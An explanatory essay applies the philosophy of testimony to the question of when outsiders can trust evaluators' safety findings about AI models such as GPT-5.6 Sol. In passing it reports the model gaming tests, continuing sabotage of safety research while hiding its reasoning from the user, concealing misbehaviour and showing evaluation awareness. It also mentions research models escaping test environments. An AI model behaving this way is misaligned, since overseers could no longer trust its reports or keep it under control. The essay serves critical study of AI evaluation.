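# When to believe an outside evaluator who says an AI system is safe

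## What do outside evaluators say about AI systems, and why must others take their word?

An outside evaluator is a person or body, separate from the company that developed an AI system (its developer), that tests the system or reviews the developer's evidence about it. An attestation is an evaluator's published statement about the safety of a system or of its developer's practices. Insurers, legislators, investors and ordinary users mostly cannot run such tests themselves, so they have to decide whether to believe the evaluator. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. Philosophers have long asked when a person may believe what others say, and David Hume and Thomas Reid discussed the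 question in the eighteenth century.

A typical statement from an outside evaluator dates from July 2026, when OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which studies scheming (an AI system's covert pursuit of goals its makers did not intend), had tested the model before its release. *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo's page of results for each model, reports in one sentence that the group found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a "substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming" than the baselines, the other models it tested for comparison.

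OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the company's own and others' tests of the model, adds a few details. The baselines were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex and some related pre-release versions. In 16% of samples, the model stated a suspicion that it was in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Its accuracy did not drop when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer questions wrongly.

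A reader can confirm that Apollo published the sentence and that OpenAI's account agrees with it, but can check very little else. Neither the sentence nor OpenAI's account includes the number of test runs, the terms of Apollo's access or the threshold for calling a risk "substantially" higher. A reader with a paid account could question GPT-5.6 Sol but would still lack Apollo's scenarios, its transcripts and the unreleased versions it used for comparison. The problem extends well beyond Apollo. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz discusses recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems, and points out that nobody outside those laboratories could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

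### Who the evaluators are and what they do

Some evaluators are nonprofits, such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and SecureBio, which tests for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Others are private companies, four of which had access to GPT-5.6 from 3 June 2026 and spent over a month trying to break its safeguards. Others are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. Nearly all of these evaluators work by invitation. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) says that safety testing depends on developers cooperating voluntarily.

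Outside evaluators' methods vary a good deal in cost and depth. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute published before it took its present name in February 2025, describes automated question sets that take days to run, tasks in which the model acts as an agent with tools, probing by human experts, and studies that compare people who have a model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

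Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, draws a more useful distinction for readers, between generating facts and analysing evidence. An evaluator generates a fact by running a test and recording what happened. The UK institute did this when it had GPT-5.6 Sol work as an AI research assistant and looked for sabotage of safety research. It confirmed no instances when the model started from scratch. When it placed the model partway through work where sabotage had already begun, the model actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs.

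An evaluator analyses evidence by judging what a set of facts supports, and most of those facts come from somebody else. Shlegeris gives the example of METR's review of Anthropic's report assessing the risk of sabotage by its own models. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, calls this sort of work holistic review. The reviewer follows the reasoning from test results to safety conclusion and looks for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

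Shlegeris doubts that the same organisation should do both, since the skills look so different. He also suspects that in the most dangerous period outsiders should generate only a small part of the relevant facts, with the company reporting the rest. If he is right about that, believing an outside analyst's verdict will usually require trusting the developer a good deal too.

An evaluator may both generate facts and analyze existing ones in the same document, and readers have to notice which it is doing. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) first generated facts. It gave the model a suite of software tasks to find its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model exploited flaws in the tests so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating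 as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It then analyzed other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI progress, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. Most readers will care about this second conclusion, which relies on OpenAI's numbers.

### The parts of an attestation

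Apollo's sentence about GPT-5.6 Sol concerns a particular version of the model and a particular risk. Apollo reached its conclusion on a certain date, with a certain level of access and a certain basis for comparison. If any of these changes, the conclusion may no longer apply.

Developers save many versions of a model during training, known as checkpoints, and evaluators often test one that is close to the released product but not identical. Among earlier models, Apollo lists tests of a "near-final checkpoint" of GPT-5.4 and an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a "representative launch candidate", but judging how representative it was requires OpenAI's knowledge. Safeguards also change late. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK institute could not properly test the final configuration of the model's defences against misuse. Transformer's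 *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that this left the public with only OpenAI's word.

Different versions of a product can have the same name. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI released a different model in ChatGPT, also called GPT-5.6 Sol, while the July model stayed in use in two other products, Codex and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August release, includes no test by Apollo. Someone who read the July finding and used ChatGPT in September was probably using a model the finding does not cover.

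Apollo's sentence is only about catastrophic scheming, so it doesn't conflict with the less reassuring results that other evaluators got when they looked at other risks in the July model. The model was highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks, and the UK institute broke through its cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. Apollo's sentence also doesn't rule out less serious misbehaviour, and METR noted that the same model cheated on tasks and concealed misbehaviour.

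An evaluator's access to a model limits what it can notice. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering. In 76% of the cases where GPT-5.6 Sol actively continued sabotage in the UK institute's tests, it reasoned about the sabotage in its chain of thought but left it out of what it told the user. An evaluator who saw only what the user saw might well have missed those cases. The institute had the full chain of thought for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for the older models, so OpenAI advised caution about comparisons that rely on it.

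"Not substantially higher than the baselines" doesn't tell readers how risky a model is unless they know how risky the baselines were. One baseline, GPT-5.3 Codex, had achieved near-perfect scores when Apollo tested its ability to sabotage AI research, though being able to do so doesn't mean it is inclined to. The most recent OpenAI model that Apollo's list explicitly describes as unlikely to be capable of catastrophic harm through scheming is GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

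Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also miss a gradual rise in risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers notice an increase in risk only above 25%, and that each of four successive models is 20% riskier than the one before. Every model passes, yet the fourth is about twice as risky as the original baseline (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Apollo protected itself against this in part by using several baselines. GPT-5.6 Sol is three steps from GPT-5.3 Codex, so at 20% per step the increase would be 73%, which testers would notice. They would still miss any increase that came before their oldest baseline.

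Finally, Apollo dates its finding 9 July 2026. Even if the July model hasn't changed since then, people may now be able to do more with it, because new tools and new software for running models as agents can bring out abilities that nobody elicited during testing. The AI Security Institute gave this as a reason to test again after release.

### Four claims that sound alike

Listeners, and sometimes journalists, treat four different statements as the same: "we found no danger", "the danger is low", "the developer's argument is sound" and "the system is safe".

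An evaluator can truthfully report finding no danger in a dangerous system if they searched too briefly or in the wrong place. The Frontier Model Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws that reviewers find in safety reasoning. That is a little too strict as a general rule, since a thorough search that finds nothing is some evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find the danger if it was there.

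"The danger is low" is a statement about the system. Apollo made such a statement in December 2025, when it judged GPT-5.2 unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. Apollo worded its July 2026 sentence about GPT-5.6 Sol more weakly.

A reviewer who analyses a developer's evidence and responds favourably is saying that the developer's argument is sound. The reviewer has looked for gaps between the developer's facts and its conclusion, but may have had no way to check the facts themselves. An unfavourable review does not show that the system is dangerous, because a developer can argue badly for a true conclusion.

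Evaluators rarely say that an AI system is safe, a claim that covers every serious risk in every foreseeable use. The AI Security Institute wrote in its early lessons that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a particular system is safe.

Someone who concludes from Apollo's sentence that GPT-5.6 Sol is safe has to assume that no evidence of substantially higher risk means no substantially higher risk, that a risk no higher than the baselines is low, and that a low risk of scheming means low risk overall. Apollo made none of these assumptions. Evaluators sometimes decline to give any finding. In February 2026, for example, Apollo gave no formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was neither a warning about the model nor a clearance of it.

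### Testimony, justification and defeaters

Apollo offered what philosophers call testimony, an assertion that somebody offers to others, in speech or writing, as a reason to believe what it says. Courtroom testimony is one special case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* starts with an everyday example, in which a friend tells you that your team won a game you did not see last night. If you know that she is a reliable sports reporter and have no reason to doubt her this time, your belief that the team won is justified.

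A belief is justified, in this sense, if it is reasonable to hold given the information the believer has. A careful person can hold a justified belief that turns out false, and a lucky guess can be true without being justified. Whether an attestation is correct is therefore a separate question from whether a given hearer is entitled to believe it, and a hearer who cannot repeat the tests has to work mainly on the second question.

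A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. There are two kinds, and they call for different responses.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. If you believe your team won, a newspaper report that it lost 3–1 is a rebutting defeater. Similarly, if someone believed, on a developer's assurance, that nobody could get round GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards while OpenAI was testing them, the UK institute's successful attacks rebut that belief.

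An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that a speaker's word is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. If a friend tells you your team won, and you then learn that she fell asleep at half-time and guessed the result, your team may still have won, but her word is no longer a reason to think so. The AI counterpart is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, testers would see good behaviour whether or not it schemes in ordinary use. GPT-5.6 Sol's voiced suspicions of being tested fell from 43% to 16%, but OpenAI cautioned that the model might be less aware of being in a test, or that its awareness might have become harder for evaluators to see.

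A hearer should lean towards the opposite belief after a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that a claim is false, but should return to their earlier belief after a full undercutting defeater, which removes the claim's support without showing it is false. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is an undercutting defeater, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol schemes. People who cite it as proof mistake it for a rebutting defeater.

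A defeater can itself be defeated. If the newspaper turns out to be last week's, the 3–1 score no longer counts against your friend. Philosophers therefore speak of *undefeated* defeaters, meaning those that still hold once all the information is in.

### Experts take each other's word too

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that experts themselves almost always rely on other people's word. If so, the public takes Apollo's word, and Apollo probably takes the word of others. Hardwig began with the layperson. Suppose that A has evidence for a claim, and that B has none but has good reason to think A has done the necessary inquiry. B may lack the training to repeat A's work, or even to follow it. Hardwig held that B can still rationally believe the claim. Otherwise, he thought, we would have to call a very large share of what anyone believes in a complex society irrational.

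Hardwig also held that B's reasons are not evidence for the claim. They show only that A knows what A is talking about, and the case for the claim is no stronger after B hears of it. He admitted that a critic could dispute this use of "evidence", but his main argument requires only that B's reasons depend on A's, so that B has no good reasons if A has none. Checking up on A through another expert, C, only lengthens the chain, which must still end with someone who has the evidence.

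Hardwig then turned to the experts, using the example of a 1983 physics paper, three and a half pages long with 99 authors, on the production of certain short-lived particles. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places then divided the work of analyzing more than two million photographs to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in their own paper was produced. Because they were all experimentalists, none of them could have made the revisions to theory that the result might require. Hardwig argued that if anybody knew the paper's conclusion, then either people can know things without having the evidence, or only the group as a whole knew it.

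AI evaluation has the same structure on a smaller scale. SecureBio's staff know how a checkpoint scored, but rely on OpenAI to tell them how it relates to the product. METR's staff know what happened on their own tasks, but relied on OpenAI for the other benchmark scores and for reports of incidents inside the company. An insurer who accepts METR's conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol cannot automate AI research is therefore also relying partly on OpenAI. On Hardwig's account, there is nothing wrong with this in itself, but the insurer's belief can rest on bad information from a source the insurer has never heard of.

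Hardwig allowed one important exception to deference. A layperson may reasonably refuse to believe an expert who has an interest in the outcome, or who is lying or covering for colleagues. He thought this mattered less among experts, because they can test each other's arguments and will discover the bias. That argument applies less well to AI, because experts can expose a biased evaluator only if they have access to the same model and records, and Holz complains that outsiders often don't.

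Hardwig's argument shows that relying on experts can be rational, but not what a hearer needs before relying on a particular expert. Philosophers fall into two main camps on that question. Reductionists hold that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons can't themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that the hearer may believe the speaker unless there is an undefeated reason for doubt.

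## May an evaluator be believed by default, absent a reason for doubt?

Suppose someone who has never heard of Apollo reads its sentence about GPT-5.6 Sol. She has no evidence that the group is reliable and no reason to think it unreliable. Non-reductionists hold that she may believe the sentence because she has no unanswered reason to doubt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their principle Presumptive Right.

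The principle permits belief but doesn't require it, so a reader may still suspend judgment about GPT-5.6 Sol. A belief it permits can be false, since a skilled liar may give no sign of lying. The principle also doesn't settle how much justification the hearer gets. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, the philosopher Peter Graham thinks testimony supplies some justification quite easily, but he requires more before he counts the resulting belief as justified. A non-reductionist who shares his view could agree that Apollo's word gives the reader some reason to believe, but deny that this is enough to justify the belief.

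### Three arguments for default trust

Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that trust in testimony is a gift of nature. If people learned to trust testimony by checking it, their trust would grow with their reason and experience. Instead, trust is strongest in small children, who have checked almost nothing, and experience reduces it. Reid thought that people have a disposition to tell the truth, a matching disposition to believe what others say, and some sense of when not to believe them. Whatever reason we have for treating perception as a basic source of justification, we have a similar one for testimony. But Reid recognized that testimony, unlike perception, requires relying on another person's authority.

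This presumption carries over only partly to an attestation. Evaluators' staff presumably share the ordinary human disposition to tell the truth, but that disposition leads to true statements only where the speaker can easily find out what is true. A parent who says the milk is in the fridge has looked, whereas nobody can simply look to see whether a model schemes. Readers also have little to help them sense when to distrust a one-sentence finding, because it comes without a voice, a face or a shared history. And Reid himself says that experience limits trust, so an insurer who has spent twenty years reading statements that companies arranged about their own products has less of the natural presumption than a child.

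In his 1992 book *Testimony*, C. A. J. Coady defended a position close to Reid's by attacking Hume, who held that we trust testimony because we have found it reliable. *Review of Coady, C.A. J. Testimony* explains Coady's answer that no individual has found this out, since each of us has checked only a few reports and knows of everyone else's checks through testimony. Coady added that experience can't really test Hume's claim. If experience could confirm that reports are mostly true, it could also refute it. But if most "reports" were false, it would be unclear that they were reports at all, and nobody could have learned the language from them. He also drew on Donald Davidson's claim that we can't interpret what other people say without assuming that most of it is correct.

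The reviewer doubted that the argument from interpretation goes very far. Brains in vats that a scientist had wired to the same illusion from birth could teach one another a language and report honestly on the trees they seem to see, yet be wrong about all of it. Shogenji, in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*, also rejects the argument, on the reductionists' behalf. But Coady himself accepted the limit that matters for attestations. He concluded that communication requires agreement and honesty about what is evident and observable, but not about theoretical matters. The reviewer's example is a community that habitually lies to outsiders about its religion, and whose lies anthropologists understand perfectly well.

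"In about 1% of runs the model continued the sabotage" is fairly close to an observation. "The model does not pose a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming" is a theoretical claim, and we could understand the phrase "catastrophic scheming" even if everything ever written about it were false. So Coady's argument gives some support to the facts evaluators report, but almost none to their conclusions. Even the facts need care, because someone has to decide what to count. For example, METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR classified cheating.

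Tyler Burge's argument is the most ambitious of the three because he meant it to hold for any rational speaker. In a 1993 paper he defended what he called the Acceptance Principle, on which a person is entitled to accept something that is intelligible to her and that a speaker presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs the reasoning in two steps. First, an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because only a being with beliefs, intentions and reasons could produce one. Second, a rational source is a sign of truth, because its perception, memory and reasoning mostly give it true beliefs in normal conditions, and it wouldn't make assertions about matters beyond its competence. Intelligibility is therefore a sign of truth, though other evidence can override it.

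The obvious difficulty is that rational people lie when it suits them. Burge replied that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests, so even a shrewd liar falls short of full rationality in one respect. On his view, a hearer may presume that a speaker isn't lying unless the hearer has "special reason to suspect" that special needs or considerations are at work.

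Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts that Burge has derived it from the nature of reason. Things with a function don't always perform it reliably. Camouflage may fail most of the time and still have the function of hiding the animal, because hiding occasionally is much better than never. People learn much of what they tell us through perception, and Burge himself had given up the view that perception must be reliable in normal conditions. Graham also sees a gap between reason's function of reaching the truth and its supposed function of passing the truth on to others.

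An evaluator that exists to catch dangerous models might miss most of them and still deserve its funding for the few it catches. Its purpose would then be a poor reason to believe it when it finds nothing.

Burge relied on competent people not asserting more than they can judge, and some evaluators' behavior fits this well. METR called neither of its time-horizon figures robust, and Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. But his principle is hard to apply here for two reasons. It covers only what the hearer finds intelligible, and a reader who has no idea what would make a risk "substantially" higher has understood only part of Apollo's sentence. It also ties reliability to normal conditions. For language, Graham takes these to be the conditions in which human speech evolved and in which each of us learned to talk, and testing an unreleased AI system at its maker's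 invitation is very different from both.

Burge would not withdraw the entitlement for that reason, because on his view it survives when a hearer leaves normal conditions without noticing. A reader could therefore be entitled to believe a long series of attestations from a thoroughly incompetent evaluator, as long as she had seen no sign of the incompetence. This position is consistent, but it will not reassure an insurer, who wants to know whether she is in that situation and can't find out by reflecting on her entitlement.

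The presumption in favour of believing everyday talk therefore applies to attestations only in a weaker form. Attestations have technical content, which Coady's argument doesn't cover. Hearers also have more reason to wonder about special interests when an evaluator has been commissioned than when a stranger gives directions to a hotel, though whether the commission undermines the evaluator's word depends on the arrangement. None of the three arguments covers the consequences of being wrong, which could be far worse for a mistaken attestation than the extra walk caused by bad directions.

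### Gullibility

Critics object that default trust would let people believe almost anything. In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker attacks the principle, which she describes as a right to assume, without evidence, that an arbitrary speaker is trustworthy. She later gave the example of an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. Under the principle, a reader with no reason to doubt the blogger would be justified in believing the post, which seems irresponsible.

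Jennifer Lackey thinks that hearers need positive reasons to believe what they are told, but she does not fully accept reductionism. In her example, a person finds a notebook that some aliens have dropped. It seems to be written in English and to record that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no evidence that this is false, but she also has no reason to think that the writing really is English or that the author wasn't being ironic. Lackey concludes that the finder would not be justified in believing it.

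The notebook is the harder case for non-reductionists. Most people know that anonymous posts are often wrong, and a non-reductionist can treat that knowledge as a defeater, but nobody knows how honest aliens are. Some non-reductionists would say that the finder may believe what she reads. Burge seems committed to this, since his argument applies, as Graham remarks, whether the source is a human, a Martian or an intelligent blob. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a reply by analogy with sight. Someone who suddenly finds herself in an unfamiliar place sees objects through what looks like a window, but it might be a screen showing a magnified picture of somewhere far away. If she may believe what she sees without first ruling that out, it is unclear why the reader of the notebook must do more.

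The same question could arise in AI evaluation. Suppose a body calling itself the Frontier Assurance Institute (an invented name) announces in two pages online that it found no dangerous capabilities in a new model. A reader has never heard of the institute and knows nothing against it. Her situation is much closer to the blogger case than to the notebook case, because she knows that anybody can register an impressive name. Few readers meet Apollo or the UK AI Security Institute this way. They usually read about a finding in a developer's system card or in the news, which suggests that somebody took the evaluator seriously. That gives them a reason to believe it, so they aren't strictly trusting by default, though a reductionist would point out that this reason is only more testimony.

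Fricker also argued that a hearer with a presumptive right to trust would have no duty to monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson replied that non-reductionists can require hearers to stay alert to defeaters, meaning that if there had been a sign that the speaker was unreliable, the hearer would have noticed it and withheld belief. Another of Lackey's examples shows why someone might want this requirement. Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin says. Kevin tells him, truthfully, that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn has no evidence against this, but he would have believed it despite overwhelming evidence that Kevin was lying, so Lackey denies that he knows it. Fricker has answered Goldberg and Henderson, and the remaining dispute may largely concern whether a view with such a demanding requirement should still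 be called non-reductionist.

Staying alert to faults is much harder with attestations than with friends. A careful ChatGPT user could have compared dates and realised that Apollo's July finding did not cover the August model of the same name, but hardly any user could have noticed that a test scenario was too easy. If the right to believe depends on being able to notice the faults that matter, almost everyone outside the field loses it. Requiring readers to notice only the faults a layperson could see would let them keep the right while missing the worst problems. Perhaps specialists and journalists could stay alert for everyone else, but the reader's belief would then depend on whether those people had access to the evidence and spoke up.

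Monitoring may not achieve much even in conversation. Michaelian, in *In defence of gullibility*, argues from research on how people detect deception that those who monitor speakers do no better than those who trust blindly. Other philosophers and psychologists read the evidence differently. The finding matters less for attestations, because their readers can compare documents instead of studying a speaker's manner, and because an evaluator can be badly wrong without deceiving anyone.

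### What an evaluator vouches for, and to whom

Some philosophers think this debate misses what is distinctive about being told something. On the assurance view, which Edward Hinchman and Richard Moran defend, a speaker who tells you something invites you to trust her. She takes responsibility for its truth, and her guarantee is at least part of what justifies your belief. On Hinchman's definition, A tells B something when B recognises that A, in asserting it, intends B to gain a reason to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to gain the reason directly through recognising it.

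Defenders of the view conclude that an assurance is not evidence. Your fingerprint on a shop counter is evidence that you were there, whether or not you meant to leave it, but an assurance counts in favour of a claim only because the speaker meant it to.

On this account, Apollo vouches only for the results of its own search. A reader who concludes from them that GPT-5.6 Sol is safe is responsible for that conclusion, and could not fairly accuse Apollo of breaking its word if the model later did something terrible.

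Qualifications and disclaimers complicate default trust in an evaluator. When METR said that neither time-horizon figure was robust, it stopped vouching for the two numbers but still stood behind its broader conclusion about the model. Such a caveat makes an assurance narrower and clearer. But if an evaluator ended a report by stating that nobody should rely on it for any purpose, that disclaimer, taken literally, would mean the evaluator was asserting conclusions it refused to stand behind. In Hinchman's sense, it would have told nobody anything. A reader could still treat the report as evidence, but she would then need some reason to think that reports of this kind are usually right, which reductionists say she needs even without a disclaimer.

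Perhaps nobody should take such a disclaimer literally. A friend who says "the ice is thick enough, but don't sue me if you fall in" has still vouched for the ice while refusing liability for a mistake. But her assurance would be worth more if she had something to lose by being wrong, and a listener can reasonably notice that.

Another question is who receives the guarantee. Apollo put its finding on a public page, so it is presumably addressing anyone who reads it. A report for a developer's safety team has a much smaller audience, and an insurer who reads it a year later is like someone overhearing a conversation. Lackey used a case of overhearing against the assurance view. In her example, your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open and, unknown to you both, Evelyn is listening. She knows as much about your friend as you do, judges speakers as well as you do, and has no more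 reason for doubt. Your friend gave the assurance only to you, yet it is hard to see how your belief could be any better justified than hers.

If Lackey is right, an insurer loses nothing merely because the evaluator wrote for someone else. But Lackey stipulated that Evelyn and the original hearer have the same background information, and in AI evaluation outsiders and intended readers seldom do. A developer's safety team knows which checkpoint the evaluator tested and can ask what a vague phrase meant. An outsider can misread a sentence that its intended readers would have understood. Overhearing also has advantages. A speaker who doesn't expect an audience has less reason to perform for it, so a blunt internal memo might be better evidence than a polished public summary. In both cases information makes the difference, and the assurance itself gives the original hearer nothing that Evelyn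 lacks.

Another objection is that Hinchman's definition requires hearers to recognise intentions about their own beliefs and intentions. Most children can't do this until they are five or six, but they learn from their parents well before then. This hardly matters for insurers, but it casts doubt on whether assurance explains testimony in general. Assurance may be better at explaining why a hearer feels let down when somebody's word turns out to be worthless.

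### Can a reader know what the evaluator does not?

An analyst might run a standard set of tests, follow the protocol exactly and write that the model failed to complete a certain task, while privately doubting it because she suspects that the test software is faulty. If the software in fact works and her statement is true, can her readers know something that she doesn't believe?

On the transmission view, a hearer can come to know something from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it too. Defenders compare testimony to memory. I can't know something today by remembering it if I never knew it. Burge made a related comparison, calling both processes "purely preservative". Malmgren quotes him in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* as saying that such a process adds no force to a justification and only keeps available what was already there.

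In Lackey's best-known counterexample, a teacher called Stella rejects evolution on religious grounds but has read the textbooks, and she tells her fourth-grade class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her and now seem to know it, although Stella doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it. If they do know it, testimony can generate knowledge as well as pass it on.

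The analyst's readers seem to be in the same position as Stella's pupils, since her statement is based on a reliable protocol, as Stella's is based on the textbooks. But the analyst's private doubt matters more, because it is more likely to come from something she noticed in the laboratory, whereas Stella's disbelief comes from her religion and is no guide to whether the textbooks are right. If the analyst's readers learned of her doubt, they would have an undercutting defeater. They may still know that what she reported is true, but only as long as her doubts are mistaken and nobody mentions them.

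In another of Lackey's cases, an eye doctor tells Persia that the drops he has just given her will make her sight unreliable for three hours. The doctor is normally reliable, but the drops have no such effect on her. Persia ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park and later tells her friend Fred about it. Her own belief is unjustified because she disregarded a defeater, the doctor's warning. Fred has heard nothing about the drops and has good reason to trust her, so he seems to gain both justification and knowledge. An evaluator who ignored a mistaken warning about its logging software could put its readers in Fred's position. They would be better justified than the evaluator, even though they know less.

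A careful reader can also end up with a true belief by luck. In a pair of cases from Goldberg, Wilma believes a normally reliable friend who says that Barney spent the day at a conference. In one case the friend knows this, and in the other he made it up but Barney happens to have been there. Wilma is equally careful in both, yet she seems to know only in the first. If an evaluator skipped its tests and happened to be right in reporting that the system was safe, a careful reader would be in Wilma's second situation and could not tell. Whether she knows that the system is safe depends partly on what the evaluator did, even if she has done everything anyone could ask of her.

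Most attestations come from organisations, which makes it even harder to say who knows or believes what. The standard example in the literature on group testimony is the UN Population Commission, which has 47 members and issued a report in 2002 covering 12 indicators. Suppose the report states that the population has risen in North America, stayed level in Central America and fallen in South America. Different members worked on different regions and did not share their findings. Until the report came out, no member believed the whole statement or had the evidence for it, yet the Commission seems to have testified to it.

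Philosophers disagree about what group testimony involves. Summativists identify it with the testimony of some, most or all of the group's members. Non-summativists, including Deborah Tollefsen and Lackey, think that a group can testify to something that none of its members has said. Philosophers also disagree about whether a group is ever really the speaker, or whether its statements always reduce to those of some individual, such as a spokesperson. If the transmission view is correct and no member of the Commission knew the statement was true, then either the group itself knew it or readers could not learn it from the report. Hardwig arrived at much the same two options when he discussed the physics paper with 99 authors.

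The members of the Commission had only divided the work, whereas an evaluator's staff might disagree. Three of an organisation's five analysts might think that the tests support "no evidence of substantially higher risk", while the other two think the tests were too weak to support anything. The published sentence would look the same whether all five agreed or two had lost the argument. For a summativist who requires most members to stand behind a claim, the organisation has testified in both cases. It would be more useful to a reader to know how the organisation settled the disagreement. A vote after everyone had seen the transcripts would give her some reason for confidence, and much more than a compromise wording that everyone could sign but nobody quite believed.

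Default trust may also apply less easily to groups. Tollefsen holds that groups can be speakers in their own right, but is a reductionist about when to believe them. Reid's dispositions belong to individual people, and an organisation doesn't have them just because its employees do. Burge's argument could apply to groups, but only if a committee with an approval process counts as a single rational source.

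### From default trust to defeaters

On the default view, a reader who knows nothing about AI evaluation may believe what Apollo actually said. But people with a serious interest in the answer usually know more. They may know that the model sometimes suspected a test, or that the UK institute thought the science too young for certification. Either could be an undercutting defeater for Apollo's finding. The non-reductionist then has to ask how strong it is against this particular claim, and whether anyone has answered it. For instance, evidence that the model behaved just as well when it didn't suspect a test would weaken the first defeater.

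It is also unclear how specific a reason for doubt has to be. Burge held that hearers may presume sincerity unless they have a special reason for suspicion. Nearly all outside evaluators work at the developer's invitation, which gives a reader a general reason to question all of them but no special reason to single out Apollo. If a general reason is too weak to count, readers may still trust evaluators by default, even in a field where most speakers share the same weakness. If it is strong enough, readers may accept hardly any attestations by default, and a non-reductionist must ask for evidence about the individual evaluator, just as a reductionist would.

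## How much checking of the evaluator do reductionists require?

Reductionists hold that a reader isn't entitled to believe Apollo's sentence about GPT-5.6 Sol just because she has no reason to doubt it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also needs positive reasons that do not ultimately rest on testimony. How much checking this takes depends on whether those reasons must concern testimony in general or only this speaker on this occasion.

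### Testimony in general, or this speaker now

Global reductionists hold that a hearer needs reason to believe that testimony is generally reliable. The idea goes back to Hume, who wrote in 1748 that our confidence in reports comes only from "our observation of the veracity of human testimony" and of how facts usually match what witnesses say. On this view, when a friend says he has a new puppy, I remember that people have mostly told me the truth, and infer that he has one.

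Hume's readers dispute whether he held quite this view. *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony* accepts that he was a reductionist, but argues that our beliefs are justified by the knowledge of human nature we gain from comparing testimony with the facts. O'Brien (2020) goes further and concludes from Hume's remarks on the testimony of history that he was not a "Humean" about testimony at all.

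A global reductionist who reads a safety report must establish from her own experience that people generally say true things. That would take far more checking of history, medicine and everything else than anyone has time for, yet it wouldn't require her to learn anything about Apollo. Even if she succeeded, her evidence would come mostly from statements about trains, dinners and the weather, from which she could learn little about whether anyone can detect scheming in an AI system. Fricker makes the general point that testimony is too varied for a single verdict on its reliability to be illuminating.

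Fricker's own view is local, in that a hearer needs grounds to think that this speaker is trustworthy about this statement. She divides trustworthiness into sincerity and competence. A speaker is competent about a claim, roughly, if she wouldn't sincerely make it on that occasion unless it were true, so someone who is wrong about most things can still be competent about what he had for breakfast.

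Fricker holds that a hearer may take a speaker to be sincere, without vetting him as a security service would, as long as she stays alert for signs of deceit and finds none. The hearer may assume competence in the same way on everyday matters, such as the speaker's name or a familiar object in front of him. On subjects that people often get wrong, she needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

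On Fricker's view, a reader may start by assuming that Apollo's staff mean what they write, but not that they can tell whether a model schemes. She needs to know something about how they test for scheming and what they could see of this model. Assuming sincerity therefore saves her little work, since an honest evaluator with weak tests is at least as worrying as a dishonest one.

Fricker also wants to keep a hearer's evidence about the speaker separate from her evidence about the claim. Suppose months of using GPT-5.6 Sol have already convinced an investor that it is harmless, and she trusts Apollo because Apollo seems to agree. She has learned nothing from Apollo, because her trust in it comes entirely from what she already believed. If Apollo agreed with things she had checked independently, that could still give her reason to trust it on other questions.

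### Checking one evaluator by asking another

The natural way to find out about an evaluator is to ask somebody, and that leads to a regress. Suppose an insurer asks METR whether Apollo is competent. METR's answer is testimony, so she needs reasons to trust METR, and asks the UK AI Security Institute. She can then ask a fourth organisation about the institute and a fifth about the fourth, or go back to Apollo and complete a circle. Either way, every reason she gets is somebody's word.

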